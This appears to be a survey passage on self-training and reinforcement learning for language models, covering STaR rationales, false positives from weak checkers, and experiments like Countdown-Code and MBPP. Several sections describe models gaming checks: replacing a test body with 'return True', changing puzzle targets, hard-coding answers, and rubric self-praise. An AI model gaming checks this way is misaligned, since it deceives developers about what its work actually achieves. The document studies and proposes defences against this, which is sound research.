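Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it got 36.6 per cent right given only the worked examples, and 60 per cent after ordinary training on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, reached 73 per cent after training on the answers. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-J got 10.7 per cent right with STaR, against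 5.8 per cent after training on the answers. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds of STaR, against 76.3 per cent for a model trained without written working.

The reasoning seems to have improved too, on average. Twenty crowdworkers compared rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30 per cent more likely to rank the later rationale higher. But Zelikman and colleagues also collected rationales that reach the right answer without supporting it. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model has to say what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer is therefore "tree".

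### Questions a guesser can pass

With five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks where guesses succeed more often, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions. It reasons soundly through 40 of them and gets them all right. On the other 60 it writes a plausible rationale and picks at random, so about 30 of its picks are right. The filter keeps about 70 rationales, and 30 of them, or 43 per cent, are unsound. With five options per question, only about 12 guesses would pass, and the unsound share would be 23 per cent. If each answer were a large number that nobody could guess, the share would be close to zero.

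The hint step makes this worse. The 30 failed questions go back to the model with the answer marked, and the model only has to write text that ends with that answer. If it still can't do the reasoning, it adds 30 more unsound rationales, and the training set is 60 per cent unsound, the same as before filtering. A retry loop has the same effect without hints. The model passes each of the 60 questions after two attempts on average, so the filter removes none of them.

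With one attempt and no hints, the odds rule predicts a better outcome. Unsound attempts pass half as often as sound ones, so $a/b$ is one half, and the unsound share should fall from 60 per cent to 43, 27 and 16 over three rounds. But this assumes that the model can replace its guesses with sound reasoning on questions that were beyond it, and training on the 40 sound rationales may not teach it how. Training on the unsound ones, meanwhile, teaches it to write a few plausible lines and commit to an answer, which it can do on any question.

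Singh and colleagues left the hint step out of ReST-EM because, in their preliminary experiments, it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of how this can happen. While testing a method they later abandoned, the researchers trained a model to write rationales with the answer in view. In one run, the model reasoned much as it would have without the hint, then added the correct answer at the end. Its reasoning had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.61 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) from that of a model without the hint, while its final-answer text diverged by about 42.5 nats.

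Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more attempts with more randomness instead of giving hints, but this consistently produced worse models. Correct answers with incorrect reasoning became much more common, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), many later variants still draw several samples per question and omit the hints.

These methods may avoid harm from flawed rationales because they start from better models. Phan and colleagues also trained on randomly sampled rationales, using a mid-sized PaLM 2 model, and found that right answers reached by wrong reasoning did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They suggest that a stronger model writes good rationales more often from the start. In their tests on GSM8K, where guessing rarely works, simple rejection sampling reached 77.9 per cent and STaR 53.5 per cent. They attribute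 STaR's lower score mainly to memorization of a fixed set of rationales, which is a different problem from unsound reasoning. But they measured only final answers, so they could have missed an increase in flawed rationales.

Models are still trained on multiple-choice questions. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, lists as a significant limitation that the model can reach the correct letter through completely illogical reasoning.

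### Keeping only certified reasoning

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested STaR on the kind of task its inventors had warned about. They used puzzles from PrOntoQA, each of which gives a list of rules, some about invented things ("Every wumpus is feisty"), and asks whether a statement is true or false. A correct solution takes one to five steps.

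LogicGuide is a tool for separating proofs from guesses. The model first restates the puzzle's rules in a formal notation. Whenever it begins an inference, a theorem prover lists everything that follows from those rules in one step, and the tool restricts the model's output to that list. Each inference therefore follows from the rules as the model restated them, but the model can still restate a rule wrongly. Such mistakes more often left the model stuck than led to a false proof. In tests with three models, only 1.6 per cent of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer.

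A stuck model may still guess, so a solution written with the tool can contain several valid steps followed by a lucky pick. Poesia and colleagues therefore compared three ways of choosing the training data for LLaMA 13B, an open model, over two rounds of STaR with 200 puzzles:

| Solutions kept for training | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Written without the tool, right answer | No meaningful gain |
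| Written with the tool, right answer | From 72% to 80% after one round |
| Written with the tool, right answer formally proved | Up to 86% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. In the first round, the certified solutions are a subset of the guided ones, so the stricter filter produced better results with less data. The difference is only suggestive, since it is six points on one model and one type of puzzle. The researchers left out a second collection, ProofWriter, because it contains shortcuts for guessing the answer without reasoning, which models quickly learned during fine-tuning.

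Unfiltered reasoning was still useful in some cases. Poesia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from law-school and business-school entrance exams. Its accuracy was 52.5 per cent before training, 58.3 after training on solutions written without LogicGuide, and 65 after training on solutions written with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned better than LLaMA 13B, so its unguided solutions probably included fewer lucky guesses.

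### Passes that took more attempts

Most mathematics training compares the model's answer with a known one, without a theorem prover. Developers who want more passes on hard problems sample more attempts. The previous section's calculation with easy and hard tasks implied that passes should be bad more often when they took many attempts. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Mining or Synthesis?* and then had people check it by hand.

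Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an attempt at some problem is sound, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that an unsound attempt passes anyway. Every sound attempt passes, so the overall pass rate is $\rho=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, and the share of passes that are false positives is

$$\Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so on any one problem, a pass on the eighth attempt is no more likely to be a false positive than a pass on the first. But needing many attempts is evidence that the problem is hard. The probability of exactly one pass in $N$ attempts is proportional to $\rho(1-\rho)^{N-1}$, so as $N$ grows, a single pass is stronger evidence that $\rho$, and therefore $\alpha$, is small. Since $\Psi$ is larger when $\alpha$ is small, the expected share of false positives rises with $N$. Rao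 and colleagues prove that the rise is strict if every value of $\alpha$ is equally likely beforehand.

A rougher estimate assumes that the pass rate of such a problem is exactly $1/N$. The formula then becomes $\Psi=(N-1)\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, capped at 1. With a checker that passes one unsound attempt in ten ($\varepsilon=0.1$), the false share is 11 per cent at two attempts, 33 per cent at four and 78 per cent at eight.

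The proof assumes that the checker is equally easy to fool on every problem, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Problems with easily guessed answers would tend to pass early, which would lower the quality of early passes. Whether late passes are actually worse therefore has to be tested empirically.

For the audit, the researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem up to eight times and automatically marked each attempt against the reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. Three mathematicians with PhDs judged 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

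| Judge | False among passes: 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The figures in all three rows roughly double. With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28 to 35 per cent in the mathematicians' row could be due to chance, but the rise from 28 to 49 is unlikely to be. Only one mathematician judged each solution, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. The first group also excludes problems where the first two attempts both passed, which are presumably the easiest, so 28 per cent is not the rate for passes in general.

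The model judges found about a quarter to a half as many false positives as the mathematicians. A developer who used one of them to clean the training data would have left in roughly half or more of the bad solutions.

Some of these solutions are very bad. In one problem, $b$ is the decimal part of $\sqrt2$, and part of the task is to find $1/b$, which is $\sqrt2+1$, or about 2.414. One of 16 samples from a Llama model computes 2.42, breaks down into strings of unrelated words, and then gives the answer as 2.414. Rao and colleagues present it as an example of a lucky guess that the checker accepts.

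### Small and large sampling budgets

If late passes are worse, sampling more attempts per problem should eventually hurt the trained model. Rao and colleagues tested this with iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than plain fine-tuning. DPO trains on pairs of attempts at the same problem, making the attempt that passed more likely relative to the one that failed. They ran four rounds and sampled 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

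| Model | Before training | 2 attempts | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

Larger budgets lowered Llama's accuracy by about a point, raised Qwen3-4B's by about a point, and barely changed Qwen3-8B's. They also produced more training pairs (16,241 against 5,246 for Llama), so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the pairs from their number. When the researchers fixed the number of pairs at 5,000, all four Llama results fell between 21.3 and 21.4 per cent. The audit clearly shows that late passes are worse, but the training results don't show that they lower accuracy much.

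In a second test, Rao and colleagues deliberately made the checker wrong by replacing a fifth of the reference answers with 0, so that only a wrong solution could pass those problems. Llama found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1 per cent of samples with 16 attempts per problem, compared with 4.3 per cent with two. Despite having fewer false positives, the model trained with two attempts fell from 20 per cent accuracy after the first round to 12.7 per cent after the fourth, while the 16-attempt model finished at 19.1 per cent. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of usable pairs.

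Their own method, PACE, returns to a hint similar to STaR's. The model makes two attempts, and if both fail, it sees one of them together with the correct answer and writes a corrected solution. The developer then removes the final answer, has the model finish from the remaining reasoning, and discards the solution if the model doesn't reach the same answer. This catches answers pasted onto unrelated reasoning, though not every faulty argument. PACE brought Llama's accuracy to 22.2 per cent, or 21 per cent without the check. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama directly on the corrected solutions instead of using them in DPO pairs, accuracy fell to 11 per cent, well below where it had started, so the DPO results are a poor guide to plain fine-tuning. The audit does not have that limitation, because it examined the samples before any training.

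### Flawed reasoning as accuracy rises

More training does not necessarily remove correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the reasoning behind three models' correct answers to a set of mathematics problems. The judge found flaws in 20 to 40 per cent of them, most often on problems that the answering model rarely solved, which fits the audit by Rao and colleagues. Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30 per cent. This is roughly what selection should produce when correct answers earn the same reward whether or not their reasoning is sound.

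When they scored right answers with flawed reasoning as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up scoring higher on AIME 2024, a competition exam. They concluded that such answers help early in training but hinder it later. The exact percentages depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many models judge too strictly and flag trivial flaws such as unsimplified fractions, while the judges in the audit by Rao and colleagues were too lenient.

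*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the false positives of a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers into six types, with help from human reviewers. In one type, called miracle steps, a crucial step or the final answer simply appears, and the reviewers could not follow how it connected to what came before.

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue that training only on samples that pass also makes models overconfident, because they never learn what a failed argument looks like. Their evidence is mixed. They ran STaR for three rounds on six newer models and measured the gap between each model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy. The gap grew sharply for Qwen-3-4B, from 0.09 to 0.27, but changed little for the other five. Accuracy rose from 45.9 to 49.5 per cent for Qwen-3-8B but fell by about three points for Qwen-3-1.7B.

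All of these results could occur without the model trying to exploit the checker. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and the filter then keeps the text around it, much as an incomplete test suite passes faulty programs that were not written to fool it. The closest thing to cheating came from some STaR runs in which Zelikman and colleagues left hints in the training text. In one question, Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the model had to choose where he might be. It wrote that people wait for flights at the airport, but answered "train station", the option marked as correct. In its training examples, the marked option had always been the right one.

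## One per cent of cheating in the filtered data: the Countdown-Code experiment

The bad samples that passed STaR's filter were mostly lucky guesses, but filtered data can also contain solutions that pass because they rewrite the test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on a data set in which about one solution in eighty cheated this way, then trained them with RLVR. Two models that had not cheated under RLVR alone ended up cheating almost every time.

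### A puzzle and its test, both writable

Countdown is an arithmetic game. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target using each number exactly once. In Countdown-Code the model receives the puzzle in one Python file and the test in another. In shortened form, one puzzle looks like this:

```python
# solution.py
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]
target = 57
expr = None        # the model fills this in

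# test.py
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    if not uses_each_number_once(expr, numbers):
        return False
    return abs(eval(expr) - target) < 0.00001
```

The model has to return both files in full, so it can change anything in either. According to the prompt, the model earns a reward only if the test passes and the format is right.

This puzzle has an honest solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10. Two of the trained models did not find it but still passed the test. One replaced the body of the test with `return True`. The other computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

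The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The researchers determine the true reward by checking the expression against the original numbers and target. They count an attempt as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The unedited test accepts only correct solutions, so every such attempt must have involved tampering with a file. The counts therefore exclude unintentional bugs like the one in the odd-length median program.

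### From teacher to student

The training had four steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher, wrote about 16,000 solutions, each with a summary of its reasoning. When it could not solve a puzzle, it occasionally edited the test.
2. The researchers kept every solution that passed, 15,599 in all. About 1.2 per cent of these, or roughly 190, were cheats.
3. They fine-tuned each student model on this set, going through it five times.
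4. They trained the students with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, making eight attempts at each. The reward was the proxy reward plus a simple reward for correct formatting. They used the true reward only to monitor the results.

The filter discarded only a few hundred solutions. Nearly all honest solutions passed, so by the odds rule the filter can't have raised the share of cheats much, but it didn't remove the cheats either.

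Khalifa and colleagues first ran the reinforcement learning alone, on eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have edited the test at any time.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions changed this for most of the six models. They still hardly cheated when reinforcement learning began, so an evaluation then would have found almost nothing, but cheating usually appeared within a hundred steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training and more than 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed under 20 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

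GRPO needs only a few cheats to start reinforcing them. Each training step covered 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, or 256 attempts in total. A student that cheated about 1% of the time, the rate in its training data, would produce about three cheats per step. If the student, like the teacher, cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve, a cheat would often be the only one of the eight attempts to pass, and GRPO gives a lone pass the largest weight.

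The comparison with reinforcement learning alone doesn't prove that the cheats were responsible, because fine-tuning on thousands of o4-mini's solutions could have changed the students in other ways. In a further run with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, which is good evidence that the cheats were responsible.

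It is less clear why the models differ so much. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that model size, architecture and earlier training all matter. The effect of size is hard to isolate because they trained all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the larger ones.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, also reports large differences between model families. In its coding tasks, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. With a prompt to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited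 about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen under 5 per cent. Qwen 3 models can still learn to hack, as Qwen3-8B did in Countdown-Code, but there the fine-tuning data contained a trick that also worked on the puzzles used for reinforcement learning.

### The share of cheats and the speed of the change

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether more cheats in the fine-tuning data lead to more cheating later. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of exactly 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. The figures below are the approximate levels at which cheating settled during reinforcement learning.

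| Model | 5% cheats in the data | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80%, reached later | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

A higher share brought an earlier start in all three models, and in two of them a higher final level.

Some of these results look odd beside the main experiment. Llama-3.2-3B stayed under 20 per cent after fine-tuning on roughly 190 cheats among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80 per cent after only 100 cheats among 2,000. The share of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number. Khalifa and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and contrast it with earlier work on data poisoning in which a fixed number of bad samples was enough regardless of the size of the data set. Another explanation is that the larger set contained about eight times as many honest solutions, and a model that solves more puzzles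 honestly gains less by cheating.

Even more strangely, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60 per cent of the time with reinforcement learning alone, but settled at about 19 per cent after fine-tuning on data that was 95 per cent honest and 5 per cent cheats. The two figures come from different evaluations, but the gap is large. Imperfect fine-tuning data may be better than none for a model that would find the exploit anyway.

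A very rare behaviour can still become common, given enough training steps. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave Llama-3.2-1B a hidden bonus for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and reached 47.7 per cent after 100 steps, when it was still rising. The experiment used a planted bonus rather than a faulty test, but its results fit the odds rule's prediction that a low starting rate only delays growth.

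The starting rate poorly predicts the length of that delay when other conditions vary. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own test function. They recorded the first step at which at least half the attempts were hacks, and found that models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when more attempts were sampled per problem or when the easy problems came first. Four problem orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed this point by 97 per cent on average, compared with four ordinary orderings. Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached it at different times. The Countdown-Code figures for 5, 10 and 20 per cent come from one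 recipe, so they could be considerably different under another.

### One trick replaces the others, and the honest work

Both models that cheated on the example puzzle did so in their usual way. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the teacher's cheats in training, rewrote the test in practically all of its hacked attempts. Qwen2.5-3B, which had only reinforcement learning, changed the target instead in all of its hacked attempts. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the cheats in the fine-tuning data taught a specific method as well as a willingness to cheat. That is plausible, since o4-mini's cheats also altered the test, but the two models also differ in size.

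The 7B model's cheating was also more rigid. It cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles when it always chose its most probable next token, and on 85 per cent when it sampled with more randomness. The 3B model cheated on about 60 per cent either way.

As cheating rose sharply in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, it displaced honest solving and the true reward fell. An attempt that counts as hacking has a true reward of 0, so the model that hacked 96.3 per cent of puzzles could have solved at most 3.7 per cent. The same model solved about 78 per cent after training without the cheats. In the two models that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, the true reward levelled off when cheating began.

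Rewriting the test works every time, while trying to solve the puzzles honestly still fails on about a fifth of them. This difference can explain why a model able to solve most of the puzzles would stop doing so. Training in Geodesic's toy model, which used almost the same figures, also ended in hacking.

The trick also works unchanged on every puzzle, which may matter a great deal. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, but the checker's error rate was identical. At the start, about 13 per cent of the network's accepted answers were wrong. GRPO training reduced that share to about 3 per cent when the wrong answers differed and raised it to about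 79 per cent when they were the same.

Because the problems share one set of parameters, rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. They suggest that rewriting the test file in Countdown-Code resembles the shared wrong answer, while mistakes that slip through weak tests differ from task to task. They have not tested this on the language models concerned.

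### Cheating on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, and from a harder LeetCode collection. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each solution exploited the visible tests, for example by copying values from them. The table gives the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests.

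| Model | HumanEval: before training | HumanEval: after fine-tuning and RL | LeetCode: after fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B was at 3 per cent on HumanEval after fine-tuning, so nearly all of its increase came from reinforcement learning.

The models had learned to cheat by rewriting tests or changing puzzles, but on HumanEval they used a new method, hard-coding answers. One problem asks for the largest number smaller than $n$ that divides $n$ evenly, and the visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy reward.

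That reading needs some caution. The HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt, including the two files and the statement that only the test result counted, so the models may have been responding to a familiar format. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 75 to 97 per cent of solutions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Finally, Khalifa and colleagues left solutions that failed the visible tests out of the percentages, because a failed attempt reveals little about how a model earns reward. The rate can therefore rise simply because a model solves fewer problems honestly. A model with 4 cheats among 80 passes has a rate of 5 per cent. If it later passes only 20 problems, with the same 4 cheats, the rate is 20 per cent. Even so, the loss of skill would have to be very large to explain a rise from 3 to 38 per cent by itself.

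### Attempts to stop it

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that cheated most. All of them brought cheating below 20 per cent, but their effects on honest solving differed greatly.

| Remedy | Effect on honest solving |
|---|---|
| Strict warning in the prompt | Fell to zero |
| Milder warning in the prompt | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
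| Penalty for detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the cheats before fine-tuning | About 78%, the highest |

Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may use the loophole, works differently from the rest. The model cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it.

The penalty reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties reduced cheating more. With $p$ at 0.25, a cheat still earned 0.75, about the average reward of a model that honestly solves 78 per cent of the puzzles, so switching to honest solutions would gain little. Penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38 to 15 per cent, and on LeetCode, from 14 to 3 per cent.

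Penalizing cheating requires a way to detect it during training. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals is enough. Removing cheats beforehand requires a reliable check of the true reward, but only once, on a fixed data set. Few real programming tasks make either check this easy. Developers can, however, make the test file read-only, as Khalifa and colleagues also recommend. This would have blocked the trick that Qwen2.5-7B learned.

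### A teacher's solutions, filtered once

Countdown-Code leaves out an important part of the self-training cycle, because a stronger teacher generated the fine-tuning data, including the cheats, instead of the students. Six of the eight students didn't take up cheating under reinforcement learning alone, so if those six had sampled and filtered their own solutions, the data might have contained few cheats or none.

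The experiment also filtered the data only once, so it doesn't test whether repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning would make cheating grow, as they can under the odds rule. Nearly all the growth in cheating in this experiment came during reinforcement learning. The models were small, and the cheating was easy to spot and took a single response. Khalifa and colleagues point out that more capable agents may spread an exploit over many steps or hide it.

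### Fine-tuning data that changes later hacking without containing cheats

Fine-tuning can prepare a model for reward hacking even when nobody has found cheats in the data. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions. A language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Before reinforcement learning, some models had SFT on answers written by a teacher that could see the rubric. Others had on-policy distillation, in which they wrote their own answers and learned from the next-token probabilities of a teacher that could see the rubric.

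After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of answers from the SFT models for praising themselves or referring to the rubric, against 1.7 per cent from the others. One answer that claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria got full marks. When the researchers had the flagged answers graded again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the average score of the SFT models fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while that of the distilled models fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The teacher wrote its answers to satisfy a rubric that the student could not see. Although those answers were not cheats, the student may have learned their style more easily than their substance.

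More varied fine-tuning data may have the opposite effect. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, using either about 13,600 examples from a few sources or about 78,000 from many. They then ran reinforcement learning on a collection of tasks called TermiGen. In a later audit, GPT-5.4 judged only 10.1 per cent of these tasks to be free of defects and 51.4 per cent to have checkers that were too weak.

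Half of the reward in these runs depended on the share of tests passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing them all. A model that passed six tests out of ten still earned 0.3. After the narrow fine-tuning, the training reward rose while scores on separate benchmarks fell. Outputs also got shorter, and the researchers found that the model often passed some of the tests and then declared the task finished. After the varied fine-tuning, benchmark scores rose, both with this reward and with one given only for passing every test.

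Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with more skills can solve more of the training tasks and so has less need for shortcuts. Under the odds rule, honest attempts would then pass more often and gaming would grow more slowly. Their evidence is less direct than the counts in Countdown-Code, because they inferred hacking from scores, output length and a reading of the model's work rather than measuring its rate. The varied set was also nearly six times as large. When they compared sets of equal size on a cleaner collection of tasks, the varied one still led to clearly better scores after reinforcement learning, but they did not repeat that comparison on TermiGen, where the hacking had appeared.

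## Weak tests and honest mistakes: the MBPP experiment

The models in Countdown-Code cheated by rewriting a file, and the same edit worked on every puzzle. Weak tests usually let through ordinary mistakes instead, such as the bug in the odd-length median program. Training rewards programs with these bugs too, so a model might gradually write more of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for this effect in a widely used set of programming tasks and found almost none. This result is the strongest evidence that training on false positives does not automatically produce more of them.

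### One set of tasks, two sets of tests

MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) comes with about three tests per task, and a later project, EvalPlus, generated about 105 extra tests for each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 of the tasks. Half of the runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other half rewarded programs that passed the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds.

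Zhang then tried the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from a second collection, HumanEval+, marking their answers with only the extra tests. About 15 per cent of the untrained model's passes were false positives, meaning attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, writing down the analysis and the size of effect that would matter before collecting the data. Zhang labels the later analyses exploratory. They are weaker evidence, because someone who analyzes the same data in many ways will eventually find a pattern by chance.

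### Errors that repeat

Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning tolerates considerable checker error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained a model on MBPP, the larger Qwen3 8B, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed every result in a group of attempts with probability $p$. This reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage becomes $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. With $p$ at 20 per cent, training still pushes in the right direction, at 60 per cent of the usual strength. The model's score stayed within a point of its score with accurate tests, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points. Reversing individual test results or attempts was more harmful, lowering the model's best score by about four points at a rate of only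 10 per cent.

These errors were random, and Plesner and colleagues redrew them each time a task came up. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random fifth of attempts. The odd-length median program then earns an average reward of 0.2 and a correct program earns 0.8, so training favours the correct one in the long run. The three tests in the median example instead pass the odd-length program every time, and more training cannot correct that error.

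Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots, and most other experiments do not either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) lists four earlier studies of noisy checkers that all treat errors as independent of one another. Evidence that training tolerates random errors therefore gave little reason to expect a harmless result from Zhang's experiment.

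### The cost on new tasks

After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests passed 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks than the models trained on the original tests. The preregistered question was whether the weak tests lowered the pass rate by less than 1.5 points. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the reduction was 0.75 points, and the bound was below 1.5 points under all six ways of calculating it.

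The result rules out serious damage, but the weak tests could still have noticeably reduced the gains from training. Training raised the models' scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter to a half of those gains.

The original tests distorted the reward. On the training tasks, the models trained on those tests earned 8.37 points more than the others, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have overrated those models.

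Zhang repeated the experiment with two more small models:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average held-out cost bounded below 1.5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preregistered |
| Correlation of early audit with rewarded false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Extra false positives on tasks the audit flagged | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | Preregistered |
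| Trend in false positives during training | Flat | Slight fall | Flat | Preregistered |
| False positives that are truly wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% | Exploratory |

For Llama, the bound holds for the two held-out collections together but not for the MBPP tasks alone, where the results varied more.

Damage on particular kinds of task might not show up in an average. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang looked at the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were known to leak. The Qwen models trained on the extra tests were 1.6 points ahead on these tasks. But five tasks accounted for most of that difference, the DeepSeek models differed by a similar amount in the opposite direction, and the Llama result was inconclusive.

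### What the tests rewarded by mistake

For the audit in the table, Zhang sampled 16 attempts at each task from the model before any training and calculated what share of the passes were false. The ranking of tasks by this share closely matched their ranking by false positives during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80 (identical rankings would give 1). On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives. A developer can therefore use a few thousand samples to find the tasks that produce most of the false positives.

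Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these "false" positives from the main model's training and judged 47.57 per cent to be wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 per cent. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault. For example, one task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the extra tests give 0 as the expected answer because EvalPlus computed it with a buggy reference solution. Other programs were correct but too slow for the large inputs in the extra tests. Zhang first estimated the share of wrong programs at 69 per cent, then lowered it twice as more faulty tests were found.

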